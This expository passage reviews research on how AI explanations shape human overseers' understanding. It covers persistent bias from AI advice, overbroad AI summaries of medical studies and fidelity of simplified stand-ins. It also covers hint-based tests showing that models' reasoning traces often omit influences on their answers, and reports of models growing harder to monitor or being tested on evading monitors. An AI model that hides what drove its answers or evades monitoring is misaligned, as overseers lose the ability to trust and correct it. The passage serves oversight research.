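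For the clinic manager, the two views predict different failures. Suppose, after the correction about `backup`, the manager reviews a script that sets `old_prices` to the price list and then edits `prices`. If the manager still thinks of variables as containers and has decided that `backup` was a faulty one, they will approve this script and every other script of the kind. If the manager's ideas are fragments, the verdict may depend on wording, so they might catch the problem here and miss it in a script that "saves a snapshot". Under either view, one correct answer after a correction is poor evidence that the misconception has gone, and correct answers on several cases that look different from one another would be better.

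### After a biased adviser has gone

An AI may leave a misconception behind even if it never explains anything. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Depending on the instructions, a majority of dark cells meant that the patient did or did not have the disease. After everyone had practised this rule, some people saw a recommendation above each picture, supposedly from an AI. It was right on 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong on the other ten, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

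In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of these ten critical pictures, compared with 0.69 for those without it. Most people with the AI still got most of the critical pictures right. Both groups made almost no errors on the other pictures.

The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a phase in which nobody had help. While the AI was present, people in the assisted group misclassified 35% of the critical pictures, against 6% in the other group. Once it was gone, the figures were 18% and 5%. A rough measure of what remained is the share of the extra errors that outlasted the help:

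carry-over = (extra errors after the help) / (extra errors during the help) = (18 − 5) / (35 − 6) ≈ 45%

In the third experiment, one group worked with the AI first and the other worked alone first. The group that began with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical pictures with it and then 33% without it, a drop that was not statistically significant. The other group misclassified 7% while working alone. With 7% as the baseline for both phases, the carry-over is about 87%. Working alone first gave no lasting protection, since that group's errors rose to 37% when they began using the AI.

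The difference between 45% and 87% shows how uncertain such an estimate is. People also differ widely in ways an average doesn't show. In the second experiment's unaided phase, the mean was 18% and the standard deviation was 31 percentage points, which suggests that many people made few of these errors and some made a lot.

People might have kept making the AI's errors because they had stopped looking closely and took time to start again, or because they had learned a wrong rule, which could last until something exposes it. Vicente and Matute think learning better explains the third experiment, partly because the errors did not decline as people kept working alone.

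Other evidence comes from new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had worked with the AI classified an average of 3.72 out of five such pictures in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.65 among people who had not yet used it. The first group had apparently extended the AI's error to cases it had never advised them on.

This happened in the third experiment even though 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's recommendations.

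Vicente and Matute's experiments do not test their claim that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", because the unaided phase came in the same session as the assisted one. The experiments examine what happens when the AI's recommendations stop. They do not show what a correction would do, because no one told participants which pictures the AI had got wrong.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

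An AI may give an overseer a correct answer with a wrong explanation, in which case no bad outcome prompts the overseer to doubt the explanation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied this with 160 people who had to identify three architectural styles from photographs. Each person classified six buildings alone, then twelve with or without help from GPT-4o, and then six more alone. The AI's answers were always right, but for one group its explanations described features of a different style, chosen to be hard to rule out from the photograph.

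| Help in the middle phase | Accuracy with the help | Later accuracy alone | Change from the first test | Score for stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 88% | 65% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Answers with wrong explanations | 86% | 63% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |
| Answers with right explanations | 93% | 73% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |

According to the abstract, wrong explanations impaired people's "procedural knowledge", their ability to do the task, but the main test of that hypothesis did not support it. People who had seen wrong explanations did about as well alone as those who had seen only answers, and better than those who had no help. They scored nine points below the group with right explanations, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.085). The two groups' reported improvements also differed by only 2.5 points, which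 implies that the group with right explanations was already about seven points ahead in the first test.

Spitzer and colleagues also point out that accuracy fell sharply when people given wrong explanations lost the AI's help. This is poor evidence that the wrong explanations did damage, because accuracy fell by almost the same amount among people who had seen answers without any explanation. People who have been able to copy correct answers will do worse when those answers are taken away, whatever explanations they saw.

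The effect on people's reasons was clearer. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. Its scores agreed well with those of two human coders. The group with wrong explanations scored significantly lower than the group with answers only (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not significantly lower than the group with right explanations or the group without help. The result is modest and close to the usual significance threshold, and it is odd that right explanations produced no better reasons than answers alone.

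If the effect is real, an overseer's verdicts could stay accurate for some time while the reasons behind them get worse. The harm would appear when the AI gives a wrong answer and the overseer needs a sound reason to reject it, but the AI was never wrong in this experiment, which took about 15 minutes. Participants could also reopen an accurate description of the styles while working with the AI, which may have limited the damage.

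### Four weeks of conversations with an AI

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*. In three sessions two weeks apart, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, judged them again, and then judged new items without help.

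The conversations improved accuracy on the discussed items by an average of 21 percentage points. But unaided accuracy on new items after the conversation was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this decline was on fake news items rather than real ones.

That figure is limited evidence of how long the effect lasts, because people judged these items immediately after talking to the AI. They may have been tired or got used to having help in that session. Accuracy at the start of a session, two weeks after the previous conversation, is a better measure of a lasting effect. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The true change could be zero or as large as the decline after the conversations.

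The study also had no comparison group that judged the news for four weeks without an AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so boredom alone might have lowered accuracy. And since the researchers had removed in advance the items that the AI misjudged, they were testing whether correct help builds a skill rather than whether a false belief lasts. Someone may fail to spot a fake because they never learned how, without holding any misconception about it. The later sessions included items that people had seen two weeks earlier, which might have shown whether particular beliefs lasted, but the researchers left those items out of the analysis.

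A randomized experiment in high-school mathematics, cited in *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), is better evidence that help from an AI can leave people less able to work alone, because it had a comparison group. When everyone later sat an exam with no AI help, the group that had practised with an unrestricted chatbot scored lower than the group that had never had one. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

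### Minutes, weeks and months

Beliefs that people acquire from an AI can last for months. Costello and colleagues, whose method Rani and colleagues adapted, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. Because the AI was correcting a false belief, the experiment does not show whether inaccurate explanations can also have such lasting effects, though it would be surprising if only accurate ones could.

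| Time until the test | Beliefs or skills acquired from an AI | Other beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | A biased adviser's errors persisted in part or almost in full (Vicente and Matute); wrong explanations may have worsened people's reasons (Spitzer and colleagues) | Students still used a retracted cause of a fire (Johnson and Seifert) |
| Weeks | No significant change in unaided skill two weeks after correct help (Rani and colleagues) | Corrections can keep working for several weeks or wear off sooner (Ecker and colleagues) |
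| Months | Weaker belief in conspiracy theories after accurate arguments (Costello and colleagues) | False claims that people have met before can still seem truer (Ecker and colleagues) |
| Years | Not tested in these studies | Childhood intuitions still slow down educated adults (Shtulman and Valcarcel) |

None of these studies gave people a misleading AI explanation and then tested the resulting belief a day or more later. Trattner proposes testing people's unaided judgment months after they practice with an AI, but has so far only simulated such an experiment, with a 90-day delay. The simulation shows what the theory implies and is not evidence about how people learn.

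Until someone runs such a test, an organisation that relies on overseers has to measure how long a misconception lasts or make a cautious guess. To measure it, the organisation could test some overseers on the day they read an explanation, others after a week and others after a month, and compare each group with colleagues who never read it. Each interval needs different people because taking a test can teach them something. Warnings and texts that directly refute a misconception may make it fade sooner, so the organisation should record who received them.

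How long a misconception lasts also depends on how soon the overseer's work exposes it. Suppose the clinic manager approves ten scripts a week, one in fifty of them fails because two names refer to the same list, and the clinic traces one in four of these failures back to the approval. The chance that the manager learns of the problem from any given script is then 1/50 × 1/4, or 1 in 200, so the first feedback takes 20 weeks on average. After a four-week trial, there is still an 82% chance that the manager has received none, and a misconception that one clear failure would correct could last for months.

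## Checking an explanation against what it explains

If a misconception can last for months before anything exposes it, it is better to catch a misleading explanation before an overseer reads it. Suppose the hospital's AI proposes the diabetes drug dulaglutide for a teenager and explains: "Dulaglutide is effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes. I recommend it because this patient's blood sugar is high." The first sentence rests on a published trial, so a checker can compare it with the trial. The second is about the AI, and implies that it would have recommended something else if the blood sugar had been normal. The hospital can test this by changing the number and running the AI again. The stated reason may also not be the real one. Perhaps the AI chose the drug because a note in the file said that the consultant favours it.

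An explanation can be checked against a source text, the model's behaviour, and the reasoning that produced the answer. Even an explanation that passes all three checks can leave a reader with a false belief, which only testing the reader would reveal.

### Summaries that claim more than their source

An AI's summary can mislead by broadening a conclusion, even if it invents no facts. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives a trial of the drug dulaglutide as an example. The trial concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, without affecting body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary left out the doses, the placebo, the time limit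 and the finding about body mass, and added the claim that the drug was safe. A panel that read only this summary would have no reason to question a two-year course, or a plan that counted on weight loss.

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries that ten models had written of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Two researchers checked the papers and the summaries for three signs of a broad conclusion. The first is a generic, a statement about a whole category that gives no quantity.

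| Sign | Conclusion in the paper | Conclusion in the AI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Patients given aspirin after hip or knee surgery had more blood clots than those given enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots |
| Present tense for a past result | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not cause significantly more of a certain irregular heartbeat | Coffee does not significantly increase it |
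| Recommendation | The results support a Mediterranean diet for patients with heart disease | Doctors should consider it as a preferred diet for these patients |

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% contained at least one of these signs. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the share rose to 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46% for DeepSeek, 65% for ChatGPT-4o and 89% for Llama 3.3 70B. Across all the abstracts, summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

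For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries written by experts for a medical news service, and these were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, the AI figure would be about 68%, which is a little over twice as high, not five times. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might well write broader conclusions than they did.

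Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's share of broad conclusions on the medical abstracts rose from 46% to 87%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this, and they tried only one wording. The result is a good reason not to count a request for accuracy as a safeguard, though only a weak reason to avoid all such requests. The odds were 76% lower when the researchers turned off most of the randomness in the models' output.

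These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones, so a later release has not necessarily solved the problem. The method also compares only wording and does not check whether a conclusion is true. Other research that the summarised paper does not mention may justify a broad conclusion.

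### How to compare a summary with its source

An organisation can adapt this method to the explanations its overseers read:

1. Break the explanation into separate claims and find the passage in the source that supports each.
2. Compare whom the claim covers, what the researchers compared, how long they watched and how certain they were.
3. Read the source again for limits that the explanation leaves out.
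4. Among the explanations whose source drew a limited conclusion, count the share that broadened it.

If 50 explanations have such a source and 12 of them broaden its conclusion, the rate is 24%. Comparing each explanation with its own source matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, Claude 2 broadened the conclusions of 10 out of 200 abstracts and narrowed those of 13. Someone who only counted the broad conclusions in the abstracts and in the summaries would have thought that it broadened none.

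Who checks an explanation also matters. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. For each conclusion, some people saw a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), others saw a past-tense version, and others saw a version with a hedge such as "the study suggests". They rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

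When the conclusion was a generic, psychologists rated it 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated it 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.53 points broader. Both models also rated generics as more credible than laypeople did. These differences are modest, and the ratings do not show who was right. But the differences suggest a medical expert could approve a sentence because they read it narrowly, then pass it to a lay overseer who thinks it covers more patients. A second AI checker may not help, since it could judge a sweeping sentence to be well supported.

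"This study suggests" is a reasonable default wording for explanations. Asked how to report a typical positive result, 64% of the human participants chose it and only 6% chose the generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the past tense, which leads people to read a claim more narrowly, but Peters and colleagues found that this effect was weaker for laypeople than for psychologists and biomedical researchers.

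Asking readers which version they find clearer is quicker than checking an explanation against its source, but it is a poor substitute. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o-mini simplify summaries of computer science papers for scientists and engineers from other fields. In 73 of 92 judgments, these readers found the AI's version easier to understand. Yet one simplification had replaced "arbitrary threshold" with "chosen limit", which omits that the threshold was chosen for no particular reason. Readers who have not seen the original paper cannot notice this omission.

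The other is an automatic score for overlapping words. Computer science experts rewrote 47 of the simplifications, with instructions to preserve the strength and scope of the claims. The AI's versions scored 0.949 out of 1 for overlap with the originals, and the experts' scored 0.349. The first figure is surprisingly high, given how heavily the AI rewrote some of the published examples. An organisation that relied on this score would have preferred the unedited versions. As Im and Färber point out, a careful rewording can keep the meaning but share few words with the original.

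### Whether a simple stand-in behaves like the model

An explanation of how an AI makes decisions works as a stand-in, or surrogate, for the AI, because someone can use it to predict what the AI will do. The surrogate may be a formula with a few terms, a short list of rules, or just a belief held by an overseer who has read "it goes by blood sugar". Surrogate fidelity is how closely the surrogate's predictions agree with the AI's actual output. For yes-or-no decisions, it is the share of cases on which the two agree. If an overseer's rule matches the AI on 96 patients out of 100, its fidelity on those patients is 96%.

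The problem is the phrase "on those patients". In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to close brackets. After "( [ ]", the next closing bracket has to be ")", because "(" is still open. Their sequences had up to 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The researchers then simplified each model by compressing the lists of numbers it uses to match one bracket to another, down to as few as four numbers per list. This kind of simplification is common in research on how such systems work.

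The simplified versions made the same predictions as the original models nearly 100% of the time on arrangements of brackets from the training data. On new arrangements, the original models were still almost perfect, but the simplified versions often disagreed with them. Someone who had studied only a simplified version would have expected failures that did not occur. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets, so it would have hidden some real failures.

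Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java to predict the next character of computer code. In the worst case, simplifying one component reduced agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. Most components showed smaller effects, and Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers simplified the models' internal workings, not a verbal account for an overseer. The same caution applies to testing such an account, because agreement on familiar cases does not guarantee agreement on new ones.

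### How little the cases have to change

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a theorem on how large a change in the cases is enough to expose a flawed explanation. The theorem compares predictions based on the explanation with predictions based on the truth, using a loss, which is a penalty for mistakes. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate.

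Suppose that on familiar cases the two average losses differ by at most ε, but that in some region the explanation-based predictions do worse by at least δ. Now change the cases so that a share λ comes from that region and the rest resemble the familiar ones. On the familiar part, the explanation can be better than the truth by at most ε. On the new part, it is worse by at least δ. Its excess loss overall is therefore

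excess ≥ (1 − λ)(−ε) + λδ ≥ λδ − ε

To guarantee an excess of at least Δ, set λδ − ε equal to Δ and solve for λ:

λ = (Δ + ε) / δ

If the gap on familiar data is 0.01, the excess loss in the region is 0.5 and the target is 0.09, the weight is (0.09 + 0.01) / 0.5 = 0.2, so one new case in five has to come from the region.

In the hospital example, the region could be patients with stiff blood vessels, whom the pipe analogy misrepresents. Suppose they make up 2% of patients, and that predictions based on the analogy are wrong 50 percentage points more often for them and no more often for anyone else. The overall gap is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which few trials would detect. If the hospital takes over a ward for the elderly, so that a fifth of its cases are new patients from this group and the rest have the same mix as before, the gap becomes 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108, slightly above the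 guaranteed 0.09.

The same algebra applies to fidelity if every disagreement with the AI counts as an error. If a stand-in agrees with the AI on 99% of familiar patients but on only half of patients with stiff vessels, its overall agreement would fall to 89.2% after the change.

The theorem assumes that a bad region exists and does not establish how likely the cases are to move towards it. The necessary change is also not always small. If the excess loss in the region were 0.1 instead of 0.5, λ would be 1, and every new case would have to come from that region. Li says the shift leaves the true model "unchanged", but the proof only limits how much that model's loss can change, and in this example the limit is 20 percentage points.

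### How to test an explanation of behaviour

A random sample of past cases is a poor test because it will contain few of the cases that matter. If 2% of patients have stiff vessels, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none, and will usually include only one to three. The checker should instead choose cases deliberately, starting with those that test the written predictions of how a simplification could mislead. For each case, someone who has seen only the explanation predicts what the AI will do, and then the hospital runs the AI. In some cases the checker should change a factor that the explanation mentions, such as blood sugar, and in others a factor that it leaves out, such as the consultant's note. The checker should report how often the predictions match the AI's output separately for common, rare and altered cases.

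Predictions made with an explanation also need to be compared with predictions made without it. Without reading any explanation, a doctor might correctly guess that an AI will recommend a diabetes drug for a diabetic patient. If a person predicts the AI's decisions correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 82% of the time with it, the useful figure is the gain of 12 percentage points.

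Tests of this kind have produced conflicting results for the explanations that language models write about their own answers. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which people found such explanations very convincing, but there was no correlation between how convincing the explanations were and how well they helped to predict the model's behaviour. In the test reported in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model answered a question, such as one about a patient's risk of heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a related question, with or without the explanation. The explanations improved these predictions for every model tested, a group of 18 leading models according to Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

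The two results are compatible, since explanations can be informative on average even if the most persuasive ones are no better than the rest. The models have also improved since 2023. But the predictor in the newer test was a language model, and a human overseer may learn less from the same text.

### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

Suppose an explanation predicts an AI's output perfectly. The overseer still does not know whether the output is right. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, demonstrates the difference with data on medical insurance costs. Because costs are numbers and not yes-or-no decisions, the measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the stand-in reproduces:

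R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between model and stand-in) / (variance of the model's output)

Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict the costs, then fitted a simple linear formula to imitate the network. The formula's fidelity to the network was 0.92. But it accounted for only 67% of the variation in people's actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for an equally simple formula fitted directly to those costs. The high fidelity score didn't reveal that the imitation missed the part of the network's behaviour that made the network better than a simple formula.

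In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained the network to predict California house prices in middle-income areas, then tested it in those areas and in the richest and poorest tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle-income and rich areas. The network predicted prices much better than its stand-in in the middle-income areas, but the stand-in did better in the rich areas. An overseer who watched only fidelity would not have seen that the network had become less reliable.

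High fidelity is still useful, because a faithful description of a bad rule lets the overseer see that the rule is bad. If the AI follows the consultant's note, an explanation that reveals this is more useful than a medically sound argument that played no part in the decision. The medical argument would lead the panel to trust the next recommendation for the wrong reason.

Whether a recommendation is right has to be checked separately, against outcomes or expert judgment.

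### Testing the reasons a model gives

Changing the blood sugar value shows whether it affects the recommendation, but not whether the AI went through the steps it reports. Developers often point to the reasoning trace as evidence of those steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning as reasoning that runs from the prompt through the trace to the answer. If some part of the prompt affects the answer while bypassing the trace, the trace may look plausible but does not represent how the model reached its answer.

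Researchers cannot observe most shortcuts directly, so they create one. The procedure in Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Among these, count the share in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

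faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Young ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and did not consistently rise with model size.

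Acknowledgement rates varied widely with the kind of hint. Hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key were acknowledged in 79.4% of traces, compared with 53.9% for hints presented as a Stanford professor's opinion and 35.5% for those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The lower rates are a concern for oversight because opinions and earlier answers appear in ordinary files and conversations far more often than stolen answer keys.

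The exact faithfulness rates deserve little weight on their own because they depend on the hints and the scoring rule. Young used an AI judge to decide whether a trace acknowledged the hint, which gave an overall rate of 69.7%. A second method, which searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to three other AI judges, gave 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young also reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an influential 2025 study by Chen and colleagues reported only 39%. Young attributes the higher rate partly to more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgment.

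Hints also test for only one kind of failure. Davies and Bearman distinguish three, each with its own test.

| How the trace can mislead | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer, and the trace justifies it afterwards | Add a hint that changes the answer | The trace does not mention the hint |
| The model needs the trace to reach the answer, but the words do not describe the computation | Cut the trace short or insert mistakes | Performance does not fall as the words would lead one to expect |
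| The exact wording carries hidden information | Reword the trace but keep its meaning | Performance falls |

Experiments of the second kind show that traces can affect answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a hint into the traces of three models to suppress something that normally appeared in over 99% of their answers. It then appeared 73 to 92 percentage points less often. A trace that affects the answer can still misrepresent when the model reached it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal states of nine fairly small open-weight models to estimate when each settled on an answer. This often did not match where the answer appeared in the trace, and the most common pattern was for the reasoning in the trace to continue after the model had settled.

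An influence may also be too diffuse to find in any one sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases many steps of a trace that never mentions it. If so, a panel member could check an argument for dulaglutide step by step, find nothing wrong, and miss that the consultant's note had biased every step in the same direction.

### What overseers see of the reasoning

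Most overseers never read the trace itself. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) distinguishes the trace from how it is shown to users, and notes that even an accurate trace can make an error hard to find. The displayed version may also leave out most of the content. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that one developer's displayed summaries contain only about a fifth as much text as the reasoning they summarize, and that one summary covered only how to format the answer.

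Young's experiment suggests that final answers can omit much of what appears in the trace. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in only about 28.6% of the answers written for the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgment, but a more ordinary explanation is that Young only prompted the models to select an answer, so they had little reason to discuss how they had chosen it. Either way, a person who read only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

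Showing overseers the whole trace is not an easy remedy. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in raw traces complained that the traces were too long and repetitive. Several could not follow how the premises led to the conclusion because the reasoning kept branching and correcting itself.

Traces may also be getting less informative. Davies and Bearman reviewed what the leading developers had published up to mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well someone could monitor GPT-6 Astra by reading its traces, and said that the model could do many more tasks without a trace. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, although its internal tests found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. OpenAI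 cautions that its findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do more than what it usually does.

Davies and Bearman report that no leading developer publishes results for all three kinds of failure, and that the published tests differ too much to compare. They recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw traces. A hospital is unlikely to get that access, so it can't rely on a developer's figure for its own setting.

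The hospital can, however, run the hint test on the text its overseers actually read. Suppose it runs each of 200 past cases twice, the second time with a note that the consultant favours a treatment the AI did not propose in the first run. The AI switches to that treatment in 40 cases, and its explanation mentions the note in 14 of those, or 35% (95% confidence interval about 22% to 50%). Some switches may be random, so the hospital should also rerun the unaltered cases to see how often the AI changes its proposal without a hint.

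With a result like this, the panel could not treat the absence of the consultant's opinion from an explanation as evidence that it had no influence. The hospital could ask the AI to disclose such influences and then repeat the test to see whether the request worked. Removing the consultant's opinion from the file before the AI reads it would be more dependable.

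## Testing what the overseer has understood

An accurate explanation can still leave readers with a false belief if they use it to answer questions it does not cover. For example, a lender's AI might give its highest scores to applicants who have had three loans. A chart shows how much each factor raised or lowered one applicant's score. The entry "number of loans: −8" could be accurate both for someone who has had one loan and for someone who has had six. Another loan would raise the first person's score and lower the second's, so the chart cannot show whether another loan is a good idea, though many readers will think it does.

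Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how well people recognize such limits. They showed 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four kinds of explanation of models that predict disease risk. The models were simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could be sure that every explanation was accurate. For each kind, participants judged two statements, only one of which the explanation settled, as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

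One explanation was a map of how a patient's predicted risk would change with two factors, such as glucose and body mass index. Most participants (85%) correctly judged a statement about what the map showed, but far fewer recognized that it could not show whether those two factors mattered most. The best result on any unanswerable statement was 39%, when guessing would give 33%. People who did well on the answerable statements did no better than others on the unanswerable ones, so a quiz about an explanation's contents will not identify who reads too much into it.

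Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest also mislead them most, but the evidence is mixed. Two easy kinds of explanation misled people more than one of the two harder kinds, but not significantly more than the other.

### Why asking overseers is not enough

It would be quicker to ask overseers whether they understood, but people judge this badly. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand how things work in more detail than they really do. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out the original procedure:

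1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

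The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to a later estimate from two of the original studies. They fell more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so people were not just becoming more modest in general. Expertise may not help. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics.

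People who can name a system's parts tend to assume they know how the parts work together. The question of how a system works can also be ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves carry sound. An overseer who says "I understand how the system works" may similarly mean that they know how to use it.

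*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to AI explanations. Participants saw a table of loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. Colours showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants explored the table, wrote down how they thought the AI worked, predicted its output in eight new questions and then saw how they had done. They rated their understanding on a seven-point scale after each stage.

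| Average rating after | 40 people with a supervisor | 107 people working alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI's estimates without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting its output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group got an average of 2.85 of the eight predictions right and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Writing an explanation made the supervised group significantly less confident, but it had no clear effect on the online group, who spent much less time on it. An organisation that asks overseers to explain a system in their own words may therefore learn little if the overseers are in a hurry. After the prediction test, the average rating did not fall until participants saw their results, although nearly a fifth of each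 group lowered their own rating before seeing them.

The last drop is weaker evidence of an illusion than the others, since almost anyone would lower their rating after getting most answers wrong. The experiment also does not show whether the explanations helped, because nobody predicted the AI's output without them.

Self-ratings give a little information about what people understand. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people rated their understanding of an AI and then predicted its decisions. Their ratings correlated strongly with one another but only weakly with the accuracy of their predictions (r ≤ 0.24). Of those who received fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of those whose explanations were only 55% correct. The ratings tracked accuracy only among people who had correct explanations and predicted well, the group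 in which an organisation has the least need to detect misunderstanding.

High ratings may accompany worse oversight. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people were worse at detecting an AI's wrong answers when its explanations were more convincing to them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by language models raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26, but ratings alone cannot show that anyone understood more.

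### When people invent the missing answer

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked at how people go beyond an explanation without noticing. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an applicant called Alex, who had asked for a higher credit limit. An AI had given Alex a score of 31, and Alex needed 50. The participants saw three explanations, one at a time:

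- A contribution chart showed how much each factor had raised or lowered Alex's score.
- A smallest-change explanation showed what Alex could change to reach 50.
- What-if curves showed how the score would change if one factor changed and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the researchers asked which factors had affected the score most, whether a given factor had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could do to reach 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

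Participants generally read the explanations correctly. When an explanation did not contain the answer, they rarely said so and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked. All nine used the shape or steepness of the what-if curves to decide which factors had affected Alex's score most. But a steep curve only shows that changing a factor *would* matter. If Alex's payment record is about average, it may have contributed almost nothing to the current score, however steep its curve. Seven people assumed that the factors in the smallest-change explanation were the most important ones. Four made the same mistake as in the loan example and inferred from a factor's contribution what would happen if it changed.

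Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky* because they hide details of how they work that the reader needs to interpret them correctly. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on the question. What-if curves are fine for showing how a better payment record would change the score, but leaky for explaining why Alex scored 31.

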